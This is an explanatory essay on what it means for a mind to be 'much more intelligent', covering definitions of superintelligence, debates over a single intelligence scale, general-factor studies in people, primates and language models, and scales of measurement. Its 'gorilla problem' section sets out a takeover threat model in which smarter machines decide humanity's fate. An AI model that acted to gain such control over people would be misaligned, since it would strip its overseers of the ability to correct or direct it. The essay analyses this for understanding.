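# What "much more intelligent" means, and whether the gap between humans and apes is a guide to the gap between AI and humans

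## What does it mean to call one mind much more intelligent than another?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about whether people will build one and whether humanity would keep control of its own future if they did. Almost every version of the argument includes the claim that the machine will be much more intelligent than we are. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this literally means a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person, but it is far from obvious what quantity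 would be a hundred times larger.

People who talk about AI often don't define their terms. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises behind 1,943 conclusions by type. Speakers had left about 40% of the definitional premises unstated, against 9% of the factual ones. These figures are rough, because the models inferred the unstated premises from the rest of each argument. Agreeing on definitions would not end the dispute over whether AI threatens human existence, which the same analysis traced mainly to forecasts and to beliefs about what causes what. But a forecast that machines will be "much more intelligent" is hard to assess without knowing what the phrase means.

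### What "intelligence" covers

For arguments about AI risk, the useful definition of intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use almost the same wording in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* and list similar definitions from computer science. Animals, people and machines can all have intelligence in this sense. It comes in degrees, since even a very simple creature can achieve some goals in some environments, and no finite being can achieve every goal in every environment. People, for example, do badly in the deep sea. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess has little intelligence by this definition because it can do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that it could not find its way to city hall. They also doubt that any single number can sum up intelligence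 across so many kinds of goals and environments.

Calling one mind much more intelligent than another makes no claim about consciousness. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stipulates that only behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces, counts for his argument. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. Intelligence also covers more than academic ability. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom along with "book-smarts".

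Psychologists have a narrower measure for people, the IQ test, which uses verbal and visual puzzles to compare a person with other people. Test makers set the average score at 100 and, on most modern tests, one standard deviation at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test also tend to do well on others, and the general factor, *g*, is a statistical measure of this overlap. Chalmers reports that many researchers take *g* to be a real ability at the core of thinking. Critics regard it as an artefact of the statistics or believe that people have several separate abilities. The evidence for *g* comes from correlations between test results in humans alone, so an IQ scale can't show how far a chimpanzee is below us or a machine above us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can already score above the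 human average on IQ tests, but that this does not establish the wider abilities such a score might suggest in a person.

### Definitions of a machine beyond us

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" matters because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He also wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. In his best-known line, he calls it the last invention that people need ever make. Chalmers's quotation stops there, but *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our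 Own?* in Scientific American gives the rest of the sentence, which adds the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

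This definition of AI++ requires that we can rank a mouse, a genius and a machine by intelligence, and also that the distance from mouse to genius is a quantity we can add to the genius's intelligence. Chalmers initially assumes a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system, and he grants that someone might deny that one exists. Later in the paper he restates the argument without it, replacing intelligence with specific capacities that we can compare between systems, such as programming skill. The conclusion then covers only those capacities and any others that increase along with them. Chalmers leaves open which ones do, though the capacity to do science seems to him a better candidate than the capacity to be happy.

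Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a looser definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote: a superintelligence is a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in nearly every domain that people care about. His 2009 essay was stricter, requiring a machine that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". The book also reserves the name "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly greater than the combined intellectual resources of present-day humanity, a much higher standard than outdoing any one person.

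Unlike the other definitions, the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry *Superintelligent* allows for tasks that leave no room to be far better than people. Nobody, however clever, can beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, therefore grades performance one domain at a time. A machine is *weakly superhuman* in a domain if it beats most people all of the time and everybody most of the time, and *strongly superhuman* if it beats everybody by a significant margin. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or at least performs perfectly where that is the limit.

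Definitions of superintelligence differ in whom they compare the machine with. Thorstad's summary uses the average human, Good and Chalmers use the most intelligent human, and others use all of humanity working together. There is also no agreed size for "far", "greatly" or "significant". Only Chalmers gives one, requiring the machine to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

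### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes three ways in which a mind could outdo ours. In the simplest, a *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a human brain copied into software. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, an emulation running ten thousand times faster than the original brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Presumably the original person would have written the same thesis years later.

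A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or when they organise themselves better. It does best on work that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, contrasts it with speed using the example of finding a fact on the internet in a hurry. A person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Companies, governments and academic fields are existing collectives, and the notes add that they tend to be slow. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop in a large chain, an employee reacts, but the chain as an organisation decided how to respond months earlier, when it worked out its procedures.

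A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, however long they spend. It need not be faster than we are, or better at the things we already do. The reading group's notes use baking as a parallel, since one baker can outdo another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

Not everyone would count all three forms as greater intelligence. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. By his usage, the emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon would be no more intelligent than the person it was copied from. Bostrom is less concerned with separating the forms because he thinks each could eventually bring about the others. For instance, a fast enough mind could do the research that leads to a better one.

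Speed and number have units, so it is clear what it means for a mind to run ten times faster or a team to have ten times as many members. Quality has no such unit, as *Superintelligence 5* observes, so writers explain it with examples. Bostrom mainly uses the difference between humans and other animals, and secondarily the difference between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it.

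### The mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein

Writers often explain a gap in intelligence with one of two comparisons. The *person-to-person comparison* uses the difference between an ordinary and an exceptional human, and the *human-to-ape comparison* uses the difference between humans and chimpanzees or other apes. Writers sometimes treat the two as interchangeable. Bostrom uses animals to explain quality of intelligence, while Scientific American illustrates the same idea with Albert Einstein and a less intelligent person. The comparisons are not equivalent if one gap is vastly larger than the other, as Yudkowsky holds.

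He makes the case with a drawing he describes in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. In everyday life, he writes, intelligence looks like a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He calls this view parochial, because people deal socially only with other people. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and it extends far to the right, past any human. This is the *single scale*, the picture in which all minds stand on one line from less to more intelligent. Many philosophers, including Chilson and Schwitzgebel, reject it.

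Yudkowsky puts the village idiot next to Einstein on his scale of intelligence because their brains are similar. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". Both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee, which could not tell which of the two was the genius. Bostrom says much the same in his 2014 book: on a less parochial view, a dumb person and a clever one "have nearly indistinguishable minds". These arguments are about how brains are built, but Yudkowsky's scale is labeled as one of intelligence, and showing that people with similar brains have similar abilities takes evidence about performance.

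At the 2006 Singularity Summit, Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to the drawing, saying that Einstein should be way off on the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He put the disagreement down to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction and associated the right-hand side of the line with computers the size of planets. He concedes in the essay that this is generalising from fictional evidence.

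Yudkowsky and Bostrom want to correct two mistakes. The first is to expect a long wait between AI that matches an ordinary person and AI that matches Einstein. Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Suppose that AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030. Someone who spaces mouse, chimpanzee, ordinary person and Einstein evenly will expect AI to reach the ordinary person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. If the last gap is as small as Yudkowsky thinks, AI could reach the ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January, leaving one day to prepare instead of ten years. Alexander once found this convincing but came to doubt it, because chess programs had taken about fifty years to climb from the worst human players to the best. The second mistake is to think that Einstein stands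 near the top of what is possible. Bostrom suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche only because we got there first.

### The gorilla problem

The human-to-ape comparison also supports an inference about what would happen to us. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls it the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible*, which Time dates to 2019. Campanella (2024) tells the background: around ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and the two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Gorillas now have, in the words of the online glossary Envisioning, "virtually no meaningful influence over their own fate". Set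 out in steps, the inference is this:

1. What happens to gorillas depends far more on human decisions than on anything gorillas do.
2. This is so because humans are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. People may build machines that are more intelligent than humans.
4. What happens to humans would then depend on what the machines do.

Bostrom's 2009 essay opens with the second step. He writes that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth.

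The argument concludes that we would depend on the machines. To show that they would harm us, it needs a further premise, that their goals conflict with ours. As Shortform summarises Russell's position, the worry does not assume that the machines are inherently malevolent. People made life hard for gorillas without setting out to, because they wanted land and timber. In 2009, Bostrom left open whether superintelligence would turn out for the better or the worse. The argument also rests on a single case, since only one species in Earth's history has come to dominate all the others in this way. That case differs from the machines' in at least one obvious respect, since we would design the machines but gorillas did not design us.

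Whether the inference holds depends on the answers to a number of questions:

- Is there one scale on which an ape, a person and a machine all have a place, when intelligence covers so many different abilities?
- If there is, can anyone say how large a gap on it is, or only who stands above whom?
- How far apart are Einstein and an ordinary person in what they can actually do?
- Do humans surpass apes because each of us has a better brain, or because each generation inherits what earlier ones learned?
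- Could a step of that kind happen again above the human level, or was it a threshold that a species crosses once?
- Would a superintelligence be able to think things that we could never follow, even with patient explanation?
- How much power comes from intelligence itself, and how much from numbers, resources and time?
- How large would the machine's lead have to be before our position resembled the gorillas'?

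## Can apes, people and machines be ranked on one scale?

The inference in the gorilla problem works only if "more intelligent" means the same thing when humans are compared with gorillas as when machines are compared with humans. It does in Yudkowsky's drawing, which places every mind on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, thinks no such scale exists. In his essay *The AI Cargo Cult: The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

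### The case against one line

Kelly thinks most technical people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius at the high end, and plenty of room above the genius. He compares this to the old ladder of life, on which fish evolve into reptiles and mammals into humans. Biologists have abandoned that ladder. Every species alive today descends from about three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so in Kelly's view a bacterium is as highly evolved as a person.

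He believes there is no ladder of intelligence either, and he challenges readers to rank eight animals, among them an octopus, a squirrel, a gorilla and a blue whale. He knows of no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though its mind is weak in other ways. He sees a mind as a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own level.

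The point about evolution barely supports his case, since equally evolved species can differ in how fast they run or how much they learn. The squirrel example is a better argument, because squirrels beat us at something that clearly involves a mind.

Kelly also expects that no machine will beat us at everything, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a tool that does many jobs does none of them as well as a specialised tool. He adds that machines as a class have outdone the human body at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. The trade-off is real, but it is between general and specialised machines. A superintelligence only has to beat people, and a general system could beat every chess grandmaster while losing to the best chess engine.

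Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against summing up many abilities in one number. Anyone who wants such a number must sort all cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure how well a system does at each, and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that a very low score on something important pulls down the total. Each step requires choices that the tasks themselves don't determine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

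Chilson and Schwitzgebel use human vision to show how hard it is to choose which abilities to count. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would exclude a large part of what most people's minds do, and much of what AI researchers have spent decades trying to build. Using human abilities as the standard doesn't solve the problem. They ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead, since apes can presumably deal with many kinds of situation too, even though they are bad at spelling.

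Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of Susan Schneider, a philosopher who describes today's chatbots as "savant" systems, far better than people at some things and far worse at others. To make one match a normal adult, its developers would have to dumb down some of its abilities and repair others. Schneider warns that anyone who expects a machine that acts just like us to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that there is any level of overall human equivalence for a machine to pass through. A climber must pass the three-quarter mark to reach the top of a mountain, but they think intelligence has no well-defined summit, and so no three-quarter mark.

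Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the intelligence of AI systems "strange" because it combines superhuman insight with errors that hardly any person would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. On a single scale, one error that bad would place a system far below us, but they think it shows only a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. They expect machines to keep surpassing us in many things and falling short in some, even when the machines are very good at the tasks that professors take pride in.

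### A machine larger than a person

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is a satire of arguments against superintelligence, dated 1 April. It gives seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no single meaning. It could refer to an average person's height, volume or weight, or to the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. A footnote adds that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". Other arguments are that humans can already be as tall as they like by standing on one another's shoulders, and that no machine is larger than the same machine plus a human.

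Size has many measures, yet some machines are larger than people. So Kelly can't validly conclude that comparing intelligence is meaningless just because it has many measures. The satire doesn't show that intelligence resembles size in other ways, though. A lorry is larger than a person on any sensible measure, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. Whether a machine could be as clearly ahead of us in intelligence is still open.

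*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the satire to reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on one dimension. (They also hold, separately, that power matters more than intelligence.) The reply adds the example of a snake forty feet long and six inches wide, which may or may not be larger than a person. It argues that such cases are rare and that a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The group thinks about intelligence in the same way. It sees no meaningful answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but says Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, a small mammal, and that nobody could make good predictions about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this.

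Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the same objection in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, it may be hard to say which is smarter, but if one is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, it becomes silly to insist that they are equally intelligent.

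The numbers in this example depend on how one counts skills. Adding and multiplying could be one skill, or two, or a thousand if every size of number counts separately. Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument in the same passage, that AIs will eventually surpass humans on skills of immense practical importance. This gives us a reason to weight some skills more than others. For someone who wants to know whether machines could take over scientific research, skill at designing experiments matters far more than a memory for acorns. The weights are no longer arbitrary once the question is fixed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, but they reject a ranking that would hold for every question at once.

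### Ranking without weights

If one person is better than another at every relevant skill, we can rank them without deciding how much each skill counts. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives an example in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly. Felten takes no side on whether human intelligence has many dimensions, but he thinks Kelly is simply wrong that "smarter than humans" would then be meaningless. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, accurate hitting, powerful hitting and other skills. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than Felten, because each of them is far better at every one of these skills.

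Felten's example is a case of *dominance*, which means being at least as good at every task considered and better at some. The table gives invented scores out of ten for two people and a computer program.

| Task | Ana | Ben | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Recalling facts | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Planning a journey | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Judging a stranger's mood | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Finding the way in a new town | 7 | 7 | 1 |
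| **Average, equal weights** | 7.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| **Average, office weights** | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 |

Ana equals Ben at finding the way and beats him at everything else, so she dominates him. Any weighting that gives every task some weight puts her ahead. The program beats both people at arithmetic and facts but loses to both at the other three tasks, so it doesn't dominate either of them, and neither dominates it. With equal weights it comes last. An employer filling an office job might give 30% each to arithmetic and facts, 20% to planning and 10% to each of the other two, which puts the program first. Both weightings are reasonable. Whenever neither of two agents dominates the other, each comes out ahead under some weighting, such as one that puts nearly all the weight on a task where it wins.

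One of Felten's readers objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder but have no such list for intelligence. This is a serious problem because dominance holds only over a list of tasks, and adding one task can break it. People don't dominate squirrels if the list includes remembering where thousands of acorns are. A tree shrew was presumably better than Mozart at something, perhaps smelling out insects. Strict dominance is therefore too demanding a test, and most definitions of superintelligence don't require it. In Bostrom's book, a superintelligence has to be far ahead of humans in nearly every domain that people care about.

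Near-dominance brings back some arbitrariness, because somebody has to judge which exceptions matter. But the fewer and less important the exceptions, the stranger a weighting has to be to reverse the order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They say this about breadth, but the same reasoning applies to ability and supports ranking Mozart above the tree shrew.

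### Do abilities rise together?

The more closely abilities go together, the less the choice of weights matters. If everyone who did better on one task also did better on all the others, every weighting would give the same order. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and psychologists have studied this pattern since. They report the share of the variation in test-takers' scores that a single general factor explains. That share would be about 10% for ten unrelated tests and 100% for ten tests of exactly the same thing.

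*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that the general factor explains about 40% of the variance in people's test scores. The best-known evidence for the factor is John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a range of 40% to 60%, and reports that the general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. So it makes little difference who wrote the test, at least for the usual kinds of test. But around half of the variance lies outside the factor, so two people with similar overall scores can have quite different strengths. The pattern also doesn't prove that a single ability causes it, because several abilities that help each other develop would produce it too.

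Evidence of this kind also exists for other primates. Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled experiments on 24 groups of primates, from lemurs and their relatives to great apes, with nine kinds of test such as reaching food by a detour or noticing that the rewarded choice has switched. One factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, and the great apes outperformed all the others. Simon Reader and colleagues used reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, food extraction and deception in 62 species, and found one factor that explained 65% of the variance and correlated with Deaner's factor. Burkart and colleagues warn against comparing the 85% with the figure for people, because Deaner's team used a different statistical method.

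The agreement between laboratory tests and reports of behaviour is the best evidence that species differ in something general. It counts against Kelly's claim that nobody has any evidence for an order, at least among primates. But neither data set includes people. Both teams found that their factor rises with brain size, but we can't safely extend that trend to humans, because brain size isn't a reliable guide outside the group studied. In a Grand Valley State University statement on his team's 2007 study, Deaner noted that elephants and whales have larger brains than we do, yet it is hard to imagine that they are smarter.

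The factor is much harder to find when researchers compare individual animals from several species. Amici and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, analysed results from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks and found no general factor. Another team found none in 23 great apes. Burkart and colleagues suggest that this is because results from individuals are noisier than species averages, and because species with similar general ability differ mostly in their specialities. They also note that a factor explains more of the variance when the sample is more varied. If they are right, primates fit the AI Futures Project's distinction, because their order is clear when species are far apart in general ability and unclear when they are close.

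Lemurs are only distantly related to apes and have much smaller brains, yet *The lemur baseline* (2020) reports that their average scores didn't differ substantially from those of monkeys and apes in many parts of a standard set of primate tests. The sample was small. By contrast, *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (2024) reports that, across 41 species, those with larger brains did better on a memory test, though scores varied a great deal. Some biologists reject the whole approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and deny that it is a trait animals have. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, have concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability.

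### The general factor in AI systems

Researchers have done the same analysis on language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) as a mental test.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
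| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These figures, the first of which comes from Krakauer's summary, are higher than the one for people. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, used a more varied collection of benchmarks and found that one component explains about half the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports that the typical correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, and that it is nearly as high when they come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The group also publishes a single scale that people use, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model.

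Benchmark scores correlate partly because later models are better at almost everything, since companies train them with more computing power and better methods. If we tested children between five and fifteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, the scores would all correlate because older children do better at all three, but we wouldn't conclude that one ability lies behind them. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will show high correlations, while benchmarks covering only recent models might rank them differently.

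Another part may come from the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the 75% result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In 2023, a team led by Burnell found three factors instead of one, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in which models people test and to benchmarks that don't cover the whole range of cognitive tasks.

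Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and companies pay to develop each one. As slight evidence for the contingent world, Epoch points to a second, much weaker component in its data. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised these as Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

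In the deep world, a machine's weak spots should disappear as it improves, and we could use its position on a single scale to predict how well it would do on a task that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, the scale only summarises what companies have chosen to work on. To test which world we are in, Epoch AI proposes a benchmark for something unusual that no company has trained for. Such a benchmark is hard to find, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

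Krakauer believes that the general factor in AI has already begun to break up. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before they answer. The second figure comes from only four models. With four models, one factor must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are too sparse to confirm a second factor.

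There is a general factor in people, one in language models, and probably one across primate species, but this doesn't put the three groups on one scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that a general factor is a feature of the population that researchers tested. An ability score estimated in one population isn't properly comparable with a score from another, even if both took the same tests. For example, people who are very good at arithmetic tend to be good at other mental tasks, but a pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic and has none of those other skills.

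### People and models on the same tests

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people and AI models on one scale by adding human test-takers to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in nine tiers from the average human to committees of experts. A single index couldn't order people and models properly, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract picture puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. To fit everyone on one scale, the lab had to leave out the benchmarks that people find easy.

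In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the lab replaced the line with four separate skills and got much better predictions of scores that it had held back. The results describe models up to the end of August 2026. On three of the four skills they came out as follows:

- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** the best models had passed every human tier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the best model scored 95% and the human experts 81%. The lab thinks this says more about breadth of recall than about doing science.
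- **Fluid intelligence**, which mostly means abstract puzzles: the best models had probably passed the average human but were behind the experts.
- **Long tasks on a computer:** the best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist.

The estimates for the fourth skill, answering older kinds of question, aren't useful because nobody has run the newest models on those benchmarks. The other estimates are uncertain too. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, so it had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human tiers differently, and in those runs models were still below the average human on puzzles.

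Models do better than people on some tasks and worse on others, sometimes by a wide margin. On one chemistry benchmark the best model scored 81% and the human experts 43%, yet the experts were ahead on abstract puzzles. Like the program in the table, a model with this profile ranks above or below a professional depending on which tasks are counted. Two models with the same overall score can also have different strengths, because the component that Epoch AI recognised in the Claude models is separate from general capability.

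Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" describes these models well. Kelly's prediction was less accurate. He expected many of the new kinds of machine thinking to be narrow and suited to particular jobs, but today's models attempt almost any task. The models' unevenness doesn't refute people who defend talk of superintelligence, because their claim concerns future systems that are ahead at nearly everything. The lab's forecasts would take models a long way towards that. If recent trends continue, the best model will match a domain expert on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and surpass a committee of experts on long computer tasks by the middle of that year. The unevenness may be temporary, or it could last, with gaps on tasks that companies neglect or that nobody has thought to test.

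### How much of the single scale is left

Minds can still be roughly ranked. If one mind is better at nearly everything relevant to a question, it is more intelligent for the purposes of that question, and arguments about how to weight different abilities don't change that. This is enough to rank Mozart above a tree shrew, and it would be enough to rank a machine that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence above humans. Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but wrong to call "smarter than humans" meaningless.

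The rest of the drawing is less accurate. Yudkowsky's line shows machines passing the chimpanzee, then the village idiot, then Einstein, and Alexander's example of dates for each level depends on that order. Actual models haven't followed it. By the lab's estimates, they were ahead of human experts on science questions from 2023 on, well before they matched the average person on picture puzzles. Whether the models of 2026 have reached the level of the village idiot or Einstein can only be answered for a specific task.

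The gorilla problem doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. It requires only that machines be better than people at the skills that gave humans control over gorillas, and there may not be many of those. An uneven profile of abilities is no protection if the machine's strengths are the ones that matter, though people who reject the single scale, such as Kelly, often sound reassuring. A system that made childish mistakes about pictures could still be far ahead of us in research, strategy or persuasion. Schneider warns that someone who waits for a machine to equal us in every respect might miss the point at which it became dangerous.

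## Can the size of a gap in intelligence be measured?

If one mind is better than another at nearly everything relevant, we can call it more intelligent, but that doesn't tell us by how much. Claims about superintelligence are mostly about the size of the gap. Chalmers, for example, compares the machine's lead over the most intelligent human with that human's lead over a mouse. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that many people expect everything to change once AI surpasses us, but that nobody can clearly explain how wide the gap would be.

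### What kind of scale "much more" needs

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much their numbers mean. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order has meaning. A runner who came second finished behind the winner, but the places don't show by how much. On an *interval* scale, differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is just the point where water freezes. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so multiples have meaning as well. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives length, time and temperature in kelvins as examples.

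Suppose we assign an ape the number 1, a person 2 and a machine 3. If only the order counts, we could just as well write 1, 2 and 300, which makes the machine's lead look enormous, or 1, 299 and 300, which makes it look trivial. So we can't tell from an ordinal scale whether the lead is large. On an interval scale we may only multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant and add the same amount to each, as we do when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. That can change the size of both gaps, but not which is larger or by what factor. Chalmers's definition compares two gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale, while a claim such as "a hundred times as intelligent" needs a ratio scale.

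People could rank things as hotter or colder long before they could say by how much. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, see no objection in principle to building scales for cognitive abilities as we did for temperature, from familiar reference points. But degrees are useful because physical laws are stated in them, so a difference of ten degrees lets us predict how far a metal rod will expand. A unit of intelligence should likewise let us predict something about what two minds can do from the size of the gap between them.

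### Brain size

The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the brain mass expected for its body size. In the best-known formula, by Harry Jerison, the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 times the body mass in grams raised to the power of two thirds. By this formula, a 45-kilogram chimpanzee should have a brain of about 150 grams. Its brain is actually about 400 grams, so its EQ is around 2.6.

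Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex gives rounded values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans, on a measure it describes as perhaps the closest thing we have to an IQ for animals. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans if we divide the values (a factor of 5 against 3), but smaller if we subtract them (2 points against 5). Alexander writes that he doesn't know which method to use. One reader suggested logarithms, and another pointed out that this gives the same answer as dividing.

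Both calculations are correct for brains, since mass has a true zero, but they can't both measure the gap in intelligence. To choose between them, we would have to know how intelligence grows with EQ. If every extra point of EQ adds the same amount of intelligence, we should subtract, and the step from chimpanzee to human is larger. If every doubling adds the same amount, we should divide, and the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true.

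EQ may not even rank species correctly by intelligence. Dolphins have an EQ of about 4, well above a chimpanzee's, but it is unclear whether they are smarter. In the 2007 study of non-human primates, Deaner's team found that absolute brain size predicted cognitive ability better than EQ did.

### IQ beyond the human range

To make an IQ scale, test makers give the test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert each rank into a score on a bell curve. About one person in 44 scores 130 or more, one in 741 scores 145 or more, and one in 32,000 scores 160 or more. With about eight billion people alive, the top-ranked person would have an IQ of about 195, and higher scores don't correspond to any rank.

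Even among humans, treating equal differences in IQ as equal differences in ability is a convention. Going from 100 to 115 moves a person from the top half to the top sixth, while going from 130 to 145 moves them from the top one in 44 to the top one in 741. The test results don't show that these are equal gains in ability, because the test makers chose to fit the scores to a bell curve.

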